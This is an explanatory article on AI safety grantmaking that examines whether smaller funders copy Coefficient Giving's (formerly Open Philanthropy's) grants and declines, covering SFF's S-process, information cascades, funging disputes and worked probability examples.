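# Funders anchoring on each other's decisions in AI safety grantmaking

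## The main funders and how they learn of each other's decisions

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of the work outside companies and universities runs on grants, and a few funders supply most of the money. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. The worry is that smaller funders and individual donors follow its decisions to fund or decline applicants. An applicant with five funders to approach would then have one real chance, and nobody could correct a mistake by the largest funder. Funder diversity here means the number of funders who would decide on an applicant independently, which can be much smaller than the number that exist. Most of the evidence on whether funders follow each other is testimony from grantmakers and applicants.

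### The funders

Coefficient Giving developed in partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The two organisations are separate. Good Ventures supplies most of the money, while Coefficient Giving's staff choose causes, investigate applicants and recommend grants. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped the couple give over $4 billion across all causes. It had also directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025. Its public grants for AI safety and related catastrophic risks came to about $400 million in 2025, and a rough outside estimate for 2026 is $1 billion. One of its grants can be as large as another funder's total for a year. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the research nonprofit Redwood Research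 runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributed slightly less than that, $34.92 million, in its entire 2025 round, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects and evaluates applications so that donors can decide where to give. The main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype. SFF's first round, in 2019, distributed about $2 million. SFF expects to distribute $63.64 million in its main 2026 round, up from an advance estimate of $14 million to $28 million.

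Nearly all of that increase is Moskovitz's money. Tallinn funded all the 2025 grants, but in 2026 Moskovitz is listed alongside him as a source for about 70 of some 115 grants. The listed amounts add up to roughly $34 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz, so Tallinn's contribution stayed about the same. SFF's own evaluators still assessed the applicants, but much of the money in the second-largest fund in this comparison now comes from Moskovitz, whose fortune is also behind the largest.

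The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) worked on a much smaller scale. It belonged to EA Funds, which pools donations from supporters of effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited resources. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) reports that the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. The total for those nine years equals one SFF round at the 2025 level. The fund closed in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) states that about $2.8 million of the remaining balance would go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Much of the testimony about funders' habits comes from people who worked at the LTFF, so it describes a fund that no longer takes applications.

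Individual donors are the hardest group to describe, because they range from people giving a few hundred dollars to founders of AI companies. EA Funds argues that a donor acting alone mostly hears of organisations with communications staff and established networks, and misses small projects that have not yet attracted much support. EA Funds made this argument while asking for donations, but it is plausible, and a donor who knows of few projects has more reason to rely on someone else's list. Donors also have fewer pooled funds to choose from. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund as well, and that Giving What We Can is changing its recommendations in this area as a result. Donors who give more than $250,000 a year can go to Coefficient Giving, which draws up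 custom "menus" of grants, partly to diversify who pays for a field. A donor who picks from such a menu adds a source of money, but the same staff drew up the options.

### How SFF's S-process works

SFF's method deserves a close description because its organisers built it to let evaluators disagree. The "S" stands for simulation. The people who evaluate applicants are called recommenders, and SFF chooses a new group for each round. The 2026 rules provided for twelve in the main round: six on a general track and three each on tracks for freedom and fairness. The steps are these:

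1. An applicant fills in one form, which doubles as a request for a speculation grant. This is an early payment that a trusted individual, chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, can approve before the round proper. It also guarantees entry to the round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one.
2. Each recommender describes the value of funding an applicant with three settings: what the first dollar is worth, how many dollars would be useful at all, and how the curve between those two points bends.
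3. The recommenders meet several times, vote on which disagreements to discuss, and revise their settings until the end of the last meeting.
4. The funder decides how far to defer to each recommender, which determines how much money each of them directs.
5. The software goes round the recommenders in turn. At each turn it assigns $1,000 to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most, and it carries on until the money runs out. The funder can then adjust the final amounts.

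If the curve is a straight line, the value of the next dollar after an applicant has received *x* dollars is *a*(1 − *x*/*m*), where *a* is the value of the first dollar and *m* the useful maximum. Suppose a recommender with $100,000 to direct likes two applicants. She sets the first at *a* = 10 and *m* = $100,000, and the second at *a* = 6 and *m* = $200,000. Her first $40,000 goes entirely to the first applicant, because she values its next dollar above 6 until that point. The software then splits the rest to keep the two marginal values equal, which brings the totals to about $54,000 for the first applicant and $46,000 for the second. The first applicant gets its $54,000 even if all her colleagues think it worthless.

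An applicant therefore needs one enthusiastic recommender rather than a majority. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF, 2023) intends this, stating in its announcement for the second half of 2023 that the system generally favours grants that at least one recommender is excited about. The 2025 results fit this. The three recommenders on the freedom track accounted for $1,561,000 of the $1,607,000 recommended to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety nonprofit, and the six on the main track accounted for the other $46,000. SFF also recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, although two recommenders publicly disendorsed the grant, which SFF marks with two asterisks beside the company's name.

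In 2025, however, SFF added a simulated participant, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averages everybody's curves with equal weight and so rewards broad agreement. It directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended, about a tenth. It supplied a much larger share of the money for a few applicants, including $676,000 of the $919,000 that went to the research organisation FAR AI.

This design gives some protection against copying. If one recommender marks an applicant down because Coefficient Giving declined it, eleven others can still fund it. The protection fails if all twelve have heard the same thing and react in the same way, and the recommenders have little time to form their own views. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes a fourth round as a recommender, in which the group faced over 200 applications with a nominal 30 hours of work each, or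 about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz puts in more than the 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still felt "starved for time". Other funders' decisions could give an evaluator this short of time a quick signal, though Mowshowitz does not report using them that way.

### How a decision reaches another funder

The simplest way for funders to learn of each other's decisions is through applications. A funder can ask applicants what other funding they have, where else they have applied and what answers they got, and an honest applicant will disclose any rejections.

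Coefficient Giving, SFF and EA Funds reach a wider audience by publishing lists of their grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also names applicants that could use more than SFF's own funder gave, with the stated purpose of connecting them to other donors. These lists show almost only approvals, since funders rarely publish declines and declined applicants have little reason to. SFF's asterisks are a partial exception, but they appear only on grants that went through. An outsider has to infer a rejection by Coefficient Giving from a missing name on its list, but the person or group may never have applied, may still be waiting, or may have received a private grant.

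Funders also deal with each other directly. In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran alongside Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with different recommenders but a similar pool of applicants and the same largest funder. SFF records that Lightspeed settled its amounts first and that SFF then used them as inputs to avoid overfunding people who had applied to both. Funders can also share whole applications. SFF reserves the right to show an application to other funders who might be interested, but promises not to share its own evaluations further without the applicant's permission. When the LTFF closed, its managers passed on almost all of its applications, where they had permission, to Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several funders use the S-process together, learn what the others want to fund, and split the cost of grants they agree on. *Closing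 the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* lists Tallinn and Moskovitz among the participants in the platform's first round, and Lightcone Commons has since published the results.

The remaining channels leave little trace. A grantmaker can write to a colleague at another funder and ask what they thought of an applicant. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF while working at Open Philanthropy, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that people she had consulted "heavily" informed her views on specific grants. She did not say how many of them worked for other funders. SFF's 2023 rules let recommenders share their own ratings privately with anyone, so long as they respected the anonymity of colleagues and the privacy of applicants. A recommender could therefore pass on a negative opinion even where an official evaluation could not be shared. People who share offices, conferences and friends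 also talk informally. Many declines probably become known through this gossip, which is the channel outsiders can check least. Gossip also tends to leave out the reason for a decline, so someone who hears "they passed on it" can't tell whether the funder found a serious flaw or never had time to look.

### How many applicants two funders have in common

A funder can copy another's decision on an application only if the applicant applied to both. The only available figure on this overlap comes from a comment Bergal made around September 2023. She had seen "some but not huge amounts of overlap" between the LTFF's higher-rated applicants and applicants to Open Philanthropy's programs, and estimated it at around 10%. If that is right, about 90% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had not applied to Open Philanthropy, so there was no decision on an application for the LTFF to copy.

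This limits the opportunity for copying, but only loosely. The figure is Bergal's impression, although few people were better placed to form one, and it covers only applicants whom the LTFF rated highly. It would leave out any applicants who got low ratings because Open Philanthropy had already declined them, and those cases matter most to the worry about copying. Bergal also wrote in the same comment that Open Philanthropy had no open applications for technical AI safety work at the time and found the people it funded there by other means. It could therefore pass over a researcher who had never applied, and a smaller funder might take that as a bad sign. Bergal advised against doing so. She wrote that Open Philanthropy's grantmakers were so short of capacity that she "wouldn't make strong inferences" about a project's cost-effectiveness from the mere fact that Open Philanthropy had not funded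 it.

Her estimate also covers only the small grants the LTFF specialised in. Established organisations with budgets in the millions have few funders to approach for that much money, and the overlap among them is presumably higher. The estimate is three years old, made before the LTFF closed and before Moskovitz's money entered SFF's rounds.

### Three forms of anchoring

In psychology, anchoring is the influence of a first number on later estimates. Here it means, more broadly, letting another funder's decision to make or decline a grant shift one's own decision, whether or not the shift is justified. Three different things can produce this pattern, and people who complain about it often treat them as one.

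- **Copying a judgement.** A funder takes another's grant or decline as evidence of how good the applicant is, which, repeated down a line of funders, can become an information cascade, where later decisions add no new evidence.
- **Adjusting to money.** A funder gives less, or nothing, because another funder is already paying, a practice that grantmakers call funging, and may do so while thinking highly of the applicant.
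- **Drawing on the same people and advice.** Two funders reach the same answer because they share staff, advisers or a donor, even if neither has looked at the other's decision, so this is anchoring only in a loose sense.

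## Treating another funder's grant or refusal as evidence

Copying another funder's judgement can be sensible for each funder that does it and still leave all of them worse informed. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), the standard economic account of how this happens, describes people who decide one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones did but not what they knew. A cascade begins when somebody's best choice is to follow the others, regardless of their own information. The paper gives the example of an academic article submitted to one journal after another. A referee who cannot judge quality perfectly, and who learns that another journal rejected the article, should lean towards rejecting it, even with no desire to conform for its own sake. A third referee who knows of two rejections should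 lean further.

### A worked example

Suppose that 50 out of 100 projects are good. A large funder judges projects correctly 80% of the time and a small funder 70% of the time, and each funds a project if it is more likely to be good than bad. The large funder declines 10 good projects and 40 bad ones. Of those 50, the small funder likes 7 of the good ones and 12 of the bad ones, so only 37% of the declined projects it likes are good.

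The small funder should therefore decline a project that its own staff like. It would also have declined if they had disliked it, so a third funder learns nothing new from its decision. If the third funder and those after it are also right 70% of the time, they are in the same position as the second, and an applicant could receive ten declines that all rest on one funder's judgement.

Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that, in a simple version of their model, if the first person to decide is the best informed, everyone else follows them. They also show that everyone from the third person on is better off if the first is slightly less accurate than the rest, because the second then uses their own judgement and the others can learn from it. This is a concern for AI safety grantmaking because the largest funder is plausibly also the best informed.

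If a large funder is right 80% of the time and four others are each independently right 70% of the time, copying the large funder gives the right answer 80% of the time. Pooling all five views, with more weight on the large funder's, would raise that to about 86%. Pooling requires funders to share what they think as well as what they decided. If the small funder in the earlier example told the third that it had liked the project, and the third liked it too, the chance that the project is good would rise to 58%, and the third should fund it.

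Cascades are also fragile because they rest on so little information. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that public evidence slightly weaker than one person's private information can break a cascade. In the example, a published result that is right about 64% of the time would be enough. In a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2024), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues note that people can pool information efficiently by watching others, but that learning can stop completely in a cascade.

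### When a decline has nothing to do with quality

The example assumes that the large funder declines a project only because it thinks the project is bad. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, disputed that assumption in late 2024. He wrote that Open Philanthropy declined the vast majority of opportunities it came across, that a decline "says nothing about why we declined", and that most of the guesses he had heard about the reasons were wrong. Very often, he wrote, his colleagues thought the work was good but either believed another organisation was better placed to fund it or had other priorities that quarter.

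Suppose the large funder declines a share *r* of all projects for reasons unrelated to quality and judges the rest as before. If the small funder views favourably a project that the large funder declined, the chance that the project is good is (0.14 + 0.56*r*) / (0.38 + 0.62*r*).

| Share declined for unrelated reasons (*r*) | Chance of a good project after a decline, if the small funder likes it | Chance of a good project after a grant, if the small funder dislikes it |
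|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 63% |
| 20% | 50% | 63% |
| 40% | 58% | 63% |
| 60% | 63% | 63% |

Above 20%, the small funder should trust its own favourable view. The last column stays the same because the large funder makes fewer grants as *r* rises but still funds four good projects for every bad one. A small funder in this example therefore has good reason to follow a grant even when its own staff have doubts, and much less reason to follow a decline.

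The 20% threshold depends on the small funder's standards. If the small funder supports only projects with at least a 60% chance of being good, *r* has to reach about 47% before that funder should overrule a decline. A cascade can also start with a later funder. At *r* = 60%, the small funder acts on its own view, so its decline is evidence about the project. A third funder who likes the project but has seen both declines should then put the chance that it is good at 42.5% and also decline.

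Muehlhauser described the reasons for declines but gave no figure for *r*. Even at *r* = 60%, a decline is some evidence about quality, and someone with no view of their own should lower the chance from 50% to 42.5%. He also had a motive to play down what declines mean, since a funder does not want its refusals to scare off everyone else. But his account fits Bergal's earlier warning that Open Philanthropy's staff had too little time for outsiders to infer much from a missing grant.

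### What grantmakers and donors report

Zvi Mowshowitz was a recommender in SFF's 2021 round, which allocated $9.6 million. Only some applicants got an investigation, usually by one person for a few hours. He wrote that under this time pressure, existing impressions had big effects and recommenders copied previous results in information cascades. He had lost his notes on one applicant, PrivateARPA, and worried that he had wrongly passed on it because of other people's "vibes". He also chose not to name several AI safety groups whose work he thought shallow, partly because he might be mistaken and did not want to start a negative cascade.

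In *The Big Nonprofits Post*, Mowshowitz (2024) urges donors to give where they have local knowledge, and to be more excited about a project they understand if other funders find it hard to assess. Obvious opportunities have probably been funded already, he argues, so those still looking for money are suspect, but a donor who knows that others haven't heard of a project has found "a great trade". Mowshowitz's *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) adds that donors should compare notes with individuals they trust. He also worries there about donors handing too many decisions to large organisations. Both posts are long lists of recommended charities, and Mowshowitz repeatedly tells readers not to copy them.

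A former LTFF fund manager, commenting on Bergal's reflections about the fund, described a similar shortage of time. Managers were often very busy and worked part-time with little support, and they relied heavily on personal networks and deferred to other people's impressions of applicants. As a result, known applicants were much more likely to get money. The fund easily supported people already in the effective altruism and rationalist communities but was less likely to find promising outsiders.

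None of this shows that SFF recommenders or LTFF managers followed Open Philanthropy's declines in particular. Mowshowitz did not say whose results the recommenders copied, and impressions of an applicant can come from anyone. The closest evidence is in the former manager's comment, which mentions in passing that the LTFF was "more likely to lean on OP's evaluation" for new organisations with substantial budgets, which took a lot of time to evaluate. This is first-hand evidence that the LTFF relied on Open Philanthropy, but the manager did not say whether the evaluations were favourable, and the remark concerns larger organisations, while most LTFF grants were small.

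The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, appealed for money after the main funders in the field had turned it down. One prospective donor commented that they were "quite hesitant" to give because so many had passed, and listed eight: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the LTFF, Manifund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the individuals Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang. The commenter argued that funders usually know things outsiders don't and have strong reasons not to publish criticism. The commenter also argued that if these funders had declined only because political advocacy is awkward for them to fund, they could have said so publicly or sent the group to less constrained donors.

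How much eight declines should count depends on whether the funders decided independently. In the worked example's terms, eight independent declines based on quality, by funders who are right 70% of the time, would leave a 0.1% chance that the project was good. If seven of the funders had followed the first, the chance would be 30%. The group said that one funder's stated reasons included having heard from third parties that the project was not a valuable opportunity, so at least one decision was probably not independent. The group's director wrote that nobody had given him specific criticisms, and that he would probably have accepted the funders' judgement if they had. He and several commenters suspected that the funders had given too much weight to a co-founder's departure.

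Someone who has worked at charities inside and outside effective altruism describes a major grantmaker that relied mainly on another funder's opinions for its evaluations and ended up funding programmes that achieved nothing. The account names neither the funders nor the cause, so it is weak evidence about AI safety.

### The case for paying attention

Ignoring other funders' decisions also has drawbacks. One LTFF grantmaker described them in a post on adverse selection, which here means that projects still seeking money tend to be worse than average because informed funders have already declined to fund them. The post gives examples from the fund's work, with some details changed and some cases merged to protect applicants.

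The LTFF once learned that another grantmaker had rejected an applicant. The LTFF grantmaker asked why and heard of serious concerns about the project leader's professional competence, in a field where mistakes could be dangerous. An evaluator reading only the application would have missed these concerns. The reason for the rejection was the important evidence, and the rejection itself was useful mainly because it prompted the LTFF grantmaker to ask.

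In another case, a fund manager spoke to several donors who had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would fund them anyway, and because donors could act faster. The LTFF had already rejected some of those projects, and the manager doubted that others would have met its standard. The donors could have corrected their assumption with one email to the LTFF.

A third example shows a downside of caution. The grantmaker had begun to investigate minor concerns about an applicant's history when it found that another funder had already paid for the project, apparently without the same checks. As far as the grantmaker could tell, none of the concerns was justified. These examples are more dramatic than the typical rejection. The post says the LTFF mostly turned projects down because it did not expect the results to justify the expense. A second funder might reasonably disagree with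 that judgment.

The post also appeals to the "unilateralist's curse". *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people, any one of whom can go ahead with an initiative alone. If each acts on their own estimate of its value, the person who overestimates it most decides for everyone, even if all of them are well-meaning and unbiased. In the paper's model, if the initiative's harm equals one standard deviation of the error in people's estimates, the chance that at least one of four people goes ahead is about 50%.

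Grantmaking often has this structure, since one willing funder can be enough. If the large funder from the worked example and four small ones all judged independently, at least one would fund a bad project 81% of the time and a good project 99.8% of the time. If the small funders all copied the large one, those figures would fall to 20% and 80%, so fewer bad projects would get funded but a fifth of the good ones would go unfunded.

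Whether heeding another funder's refusal is worthwhile depends on how much harm bad projects do. A member of the team at Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, made this point in reply to the LTFF post. If one project in 100 is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth nothing, funding all of them gains 600, before counting the cost of the grants. If instead two are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, funding everything loses 1,000, and careful screening matters much more. The commenter thought AI safety was closer to the first case. Another reader objected that a clumsy advocate or someone careless with dangerous information could do damage far beyond the money spent. Other funders' refusals therefore matter more for advocacy or sensitive research than for, say, a student's living costs.

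Funders can also guard against the unilateralist's curse without copying each other. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person ask what the initiative is worth assuming they are the most optimistic member of the group. In a version of their model where initiatives are worth zero on average and vary by one unit, each member of a group of two should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each member of a group of four only if it is above 1. A small funder could raise its bar in this way without knowing what Open Philanthropy had decided. The LTFF post warns against too much coordination, because well-coordinated grantmakers are more likely to make the same mistakes, and a network of independent funders is more likely to catch an unusual project that turns out to be excellent.

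### Doing the opposite of the largest funder

Michael Dickens, an individual donor, wrote in an account of his choices that as a rule of thumb he did not want to fund anything Open Philanthropy had funded, because he was 80% confident that it had bad judgement on AI policy. A commenter called this bizarre, since poor judgement is a reason to ignore a funder, and doing the opposite makes sense only if the funder is reliably wrong. The commenter would have had more sympathy if Dickens had argued that other kinds of policy work were short of money.

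The worked example supports the objection. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy's judgement is no better than a coin toss and a 20% chance that it is right 80% of the time. A grant should still raise the chance that a project is good from 50% to 56%. It would count against the project only if the coin toss in the first scenario were replaced by judgement that is right less than 42.5% of the time.

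In his reply, Dickens made a weaker claim than his rule. He said a grant from Open Philanthropy was weak to moderate evidence that a group followed a strategy he thought ineffective. He wanted to support policy groups that explicitly put preventing human extinction first or that worked against AI companies, and he believed Open Philanthropy avoided them. A grant could therefore count against a group by his standards even if Open Philanthropy chose well by its own. His belief about Open Philanthropy is disputed. Muehlhauser wrote that several of its grantees regularly criticised leading AI companies, and that organisations it had directed money to often backed policies those companies opposed. The rule made little difference in the end, because Dickens looked at what each group was doing and no longer needed to guess from its funders.

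### An experiment with the Gates Foundation's name

A field experiment outside AI safety measured how strongly donors respond to another funder's choice, which testimony cannot show. Karlan and List (2012) describe it in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*. They worked with TechnoServe, a charity that helps people in poor countries build up businesses and farms. In December 2009, TechnoServe wrote to 61,483 people who had given to other charities but never to it. Every letter offered to match donations two to one. A random half named the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation as the source of the matching money, and the other half did not name the donor.

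Naming the foundation raised the share of recipients who gave within three months from 0.8% to 1.1%, and average revenue per letter from $0.34 to $0.49. The size of each gift did not rise significantly, so the increase came mainly from people who would otherwise have given nothing. These people were also more likely to give after the match ended, which Karlan and List took as a sign that the name had changed their view of the charity's quality.

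The effect came from people who had previously given to poverty charities that the Gates Foundation also supported. The researchers found no effect among the other recipients. This fits the idea that a grant persuades people who know the funder and trust its judgement in that field, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Karlan and List are more cautious in the abstract of the later version, where they call the results consistent with a signal of quality and say they have not ruled out other explanations.

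The experiment is only loosely comparable to AI safety grantmaking. The recipients were members of the public answering a letter, most of whom had little reason to investigate, while a grantmaker has an application to read and can ask questions. The experiment did not test whether the people who followed the foundation made better choices. It also cannot show how far donors follow a refusal, because every recipient learned of a funder's support and none learned that the Gates Foundation had turned a charity down.

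## Cutting a grant because another funder is paying

Funging means giving a project less because another funder is already paying. The term comes from "fungible", since the funder treats another funder's dollar as a substitute for its own. Funging is full when the funder cuts its grant by a dollar for every dollar the project gets elsewhere, and partial when it cuts by less.

Copying and funging have opposite effects. Suppose SFF learns that Open Philanthropy has funded a project. If SFF copies the judgement, it thinks better of the project and gives more, but if it funges, it sees a smaller need and gives less. After a decline, copying leads SFF to give less and funging leads it to give more. Funging therefore can't explain why an applicant fails to raise money anywhere after Open Philanthropy says no.

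Both habits can still leave a project with one effective funder. Copying does this through an information cascade. A large funder that cuts its grant by the full amount others give determines the project's total budget, so a smaller funder's grant changes only who pays.

### The $200,000 case

The first public account of the best-known example in AI safety was mistaken. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeating a secondhand story, wrote that Open Philanthropy had promised a project a grant, learned that SFF had also promised money, and cut its own grant by exactly SFF's amount. After hearing from a person involved, the commenter withdrew the allegation and apologised, writing that "there were no broken promises".

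The person involved, who asked to stay anonymous, gave a different order of events. The project applied to Open Philanthropy and was in active discussions with it in late 2022 or early 2023. At some point the project received $200,000 through SFF's speculation grants. Open Philanthropy then confirmed that it would fund the lower of the project's budget scenarios, minus the $200,000.

Suppose the lower budget was $600,000. Without SFF, Open Philanthropy would have paid all of it. With SFF's $200,000, Open Philanthropy paid $400,000, so the project had no more money than before and Open Philanthropy had $200,000 more for other things. The applicant understood why Open Philanthropy would not pay the full amount on top of SFF's grant, but thought it was wrong to cut its own grant by the full amount of SFF's without talking to SFF. The loss to SFF's donor depends on what Open Philanthropy did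 with the savings, and was small if it spent them on something SFF's evaluators also liked.

The speculation grant also had some value as insurance. If there was an even chance that Open Philanthropy would decline, a $200,000 grant made beforehand added $100,000 on average, because it added the full amount if Open Philanthropy declined and nothing otherwise.

Poor communication may have been part of the problem. Some of SFF's money was unrestricted, so the project could have spent it outside the programme Open Philanthropy was considering. The applicant regretted not making this clear, but did not claim to know what Open Philanthropy would have done if they had.

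An Open Philanthropy employee responded to the original allegation, saying they had checked internally but could not identify the project, and asked for details. The employee agreed that it is not good for a funder to reduce its grant by the full amount other grantmakers give "after agreeing to fund something". In the corrected account, Open Philanthropy had not yet agreed to anything, so this concession does not apply. The evidence is one anonymous account passed on by a third party, although another commenter had also heard of the case.

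### How much to cut

In the same discussion, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind Lightcone Commons, described how he handles this as a recommender for SFF and Lightspeed Grants. In his example, two funders give similar amounts each year but want a project to receive different totals, *A* and *B*. Each pays half of its preferred total, so the project gets (*A* + *B*)/2. The table shows the result if Funder A prefers a total of $300,000 and Funder B prefers $500,000.

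| What the funders do | Funder A pays | Funder B pays | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ignores the other | $300,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| A pays first and B funges fully | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| B pays first and A funges fully | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Habryka's rule | $150,000 | $250,000 | $400,000 |

If the funders ignore each other, the project gets more than either thinks it should have. With full funging, it gets $500,000 whoever goes first, but Funder A pays either $300,000 or nothing, so it has a strong reason to wait. Habryka's rule removes that reason because the order no longer matters. It also leaves the project with $100,000 less than full funging would, so it is better for the funders than for the applicant.

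Habryka would apply the same total if he had already paid. If he had given $300,000 and another funder then raised the total to $500,000, he would think it reasonable to cut his own grant by $100,000. But he thought funders should usually not cut money they had promised. He said full funging "seems quite bad" and thought it makes fundraising harder.

The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda defended Open Philanthropy by citing his own experience. It had approved a grant to him, but another grantmaker then gave him a smaller amount, so Open Philanthropy paid only the difference. He called this "extremely reasonable". The money covered his salary for a fixed period of research, some of it already done, after a grant from the collapsed crypto exchange FTX had fallen through. He would not have worked longer for more money. He never told the other grantmaker what had happened, and later thought he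 perhaps should have.

Nanda gave two general arguments for cutting a grant when another funder is paying. First, a funder may want to pay only its fair share, and promising the full amount and reducing it if somebody else joins is faster than waiting for every other funder to decide. Second, a project may do worse with more money. He imagined one that would do well with $100,000 but expand too fast with $200,000, which he said had happened to several AI safety projects he knew of. If SFF and Open Philanthropy each gave that project $100,000, Open Philanthropy might think its own grant had done harm.

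His arguments are strongest for a fixed cost such as his salary. They apply less clearly to the $200,000 case, because the project had also planned for a higher budget. Open Philanthropy may have thought the additional work was not worth paying for, but that is a judgement about the project with which SFF's evaluators could reasonably have disagreed.

Nanda also conceded that the practice has drawbacks. It gives applicants a reason to hide other funding, because under full funging an applicant who discloses $200,000 from another funder has their grant cut by the same amount. Dishonest answers would make all coordination between funders harder. The practice also discourages other grantmakers from supporting anything Open Philanthropy might fund, so a project could lose its other potential funders before Open Philanthropy had made a decision. Nanda thought partial funging was probably better.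 If Open Philanthropy had cut its grant by half of SFF's $200,000, the project would have gained $100,000 and each funder would have kept some influence over the total.

### Waiting to be the last resort

A smaller funder that expects others to cut their grants when it gives can respond by waiting. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* contrasts charity with investment, where the earliest investors get the most equity for their money, so everybody wants to be first. Charitable funders want to be last, because if others pay for the projects they all like, each has more money left for the projects only it likes.

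Waiting is risky if everybody does it. Suppose two funders each value a project at twice its cost, and either could pay for all of it. Each would rather pay than lose the project, but would prefer the other to pay. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If the funders can't consult each other and each waits half the time, neither can do better by changing its strategy. Paying yields half the project's value after subtracting the cost, and waiting yields the same on average, because the other funder pays half the time. The project then goes unfunded a quarter of the time. Adding funders can make this worse if they all hope someone else will pay. With five such funders, the project goes unfunded 42% of the time, because each has more funders to rely on. Real funders can usually avoid this by talking to each other.

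Mowshowitz objects to the strategy for a different reason, which is its effect on charities. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, he tells donors who always insist on being the "funder of last resort" that they are "defecting" and should stop. Suppose two groups have equally good core programmes and $500,000 each. One pays for its core programme and asks for help with something less important. The other spends the money on lesser projects and warns that its core programme will close. A donor who considers only what the next dollar will do would rescue the second group, even though it is badly managed. He wants donors to also support good past work, and not to worry much about modest overfunding, since relief from fundraising is valuable in itself.

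He does take other funders into account, however. As an SFF recommender in 2025, he gave low priority to training and to organisations that support the field as a whole, partly because he expected others to fund them. His list also marks the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group he rates highly, as needing no money for now. He objects to requiring that an organisation be about to collapse before supporting it.

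The LTFF may have had a rule that went further than full funging. When EA Funds announced in 2023 that it would become more independent of Open Philanthropy, one commenter understood that anyone who had received Open Philanthropy money, or might receive it later, was ineligible for the LTFF by default, and asked whether that would change. This is weak evidence, because the comment wasn't a statement by the fund. Under such a rule, an applicant who had $20,000 from Open Philanthropy and needed $60,000 would get nothing from the LTFF. Such a rule might also help explain why Bergal saw so little overlap between the two funders' applicants. The LTFF closed in August 2026, so no such rule applies now.

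Lightcone Commons tries to remove any advantage to waiting by setting each funder's share of a joint grant in proportion to how much it gives in that round. If one funder gives $2 million and another gives $20 million, they would pay $50,000 and $500,000 towards a $550,000 project. This handles unequal funders better than Habryka's half-and-half split, and Lightcone Commons describes it as imperfect but good enough. The method counts only money given in the round, so a donor who gives mostly elsewhere pays a smaller share than their total giving would imply.

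### Paying funders to go first

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) speculation grants reward people for acting early. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* reported that about 40 people could approve them in February 2025, with a combined budget of around $20 million. SFF subtracts each speculation grant from the amount its next round recommends. If an applicant gets $50,000 early and the round recommends $120,000, SFF recommends another $70,000. If the round recommends only $30,000, the applicant keeps the $50,000 and gets no more. The subtraction resembles full funging, but Tallinn funded both payments and SFF announces the rule in advance, so no other funder loses its influence.

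SFF later rewards each person who approved a speculation grant by increasing their budget according to how highly the next round's recommenders value the grant. In SFF's example, someone with $200,000 to direct approves a $50,000 grant. The recommenders value it highly, so SFF adds $99,000, which leaves that person with $249,000 for future grants.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum has proposed something similar between separate funders. A small funder gives a project $50,000, Coefficient Giving later gives it $500,000, and the project uses $50,000 of that to repay the small funder. The project ends up with $500,000, the same as if Coefficient Giving had cut its grant by the full $50,000, but the small funder gets its money back. The commenter thought this would be useful if small funders are faster and achieve more per dollar. But it would also give small funders a reason to choose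 projects they expect Coefficient Giving to like. SFF's system gives people a similar reason to guess what recommenders will want, although people may also spend their budgets on grants they expect the recommenders to undervalue.

SFF's matching pledges increase its contribution to a project when another donor gives. SFF began the programme in 2025 and continued it in the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. If a donor gives a project $10,000 and another funder cuts its own grant by the same amount, the project gains nothing. If the other funder ignores the donation, the project gains $10,000. If SFF matches the donation one-to-one, the project gains $20,000, and if SFF pays $2 for each $1, it gains $30,000.

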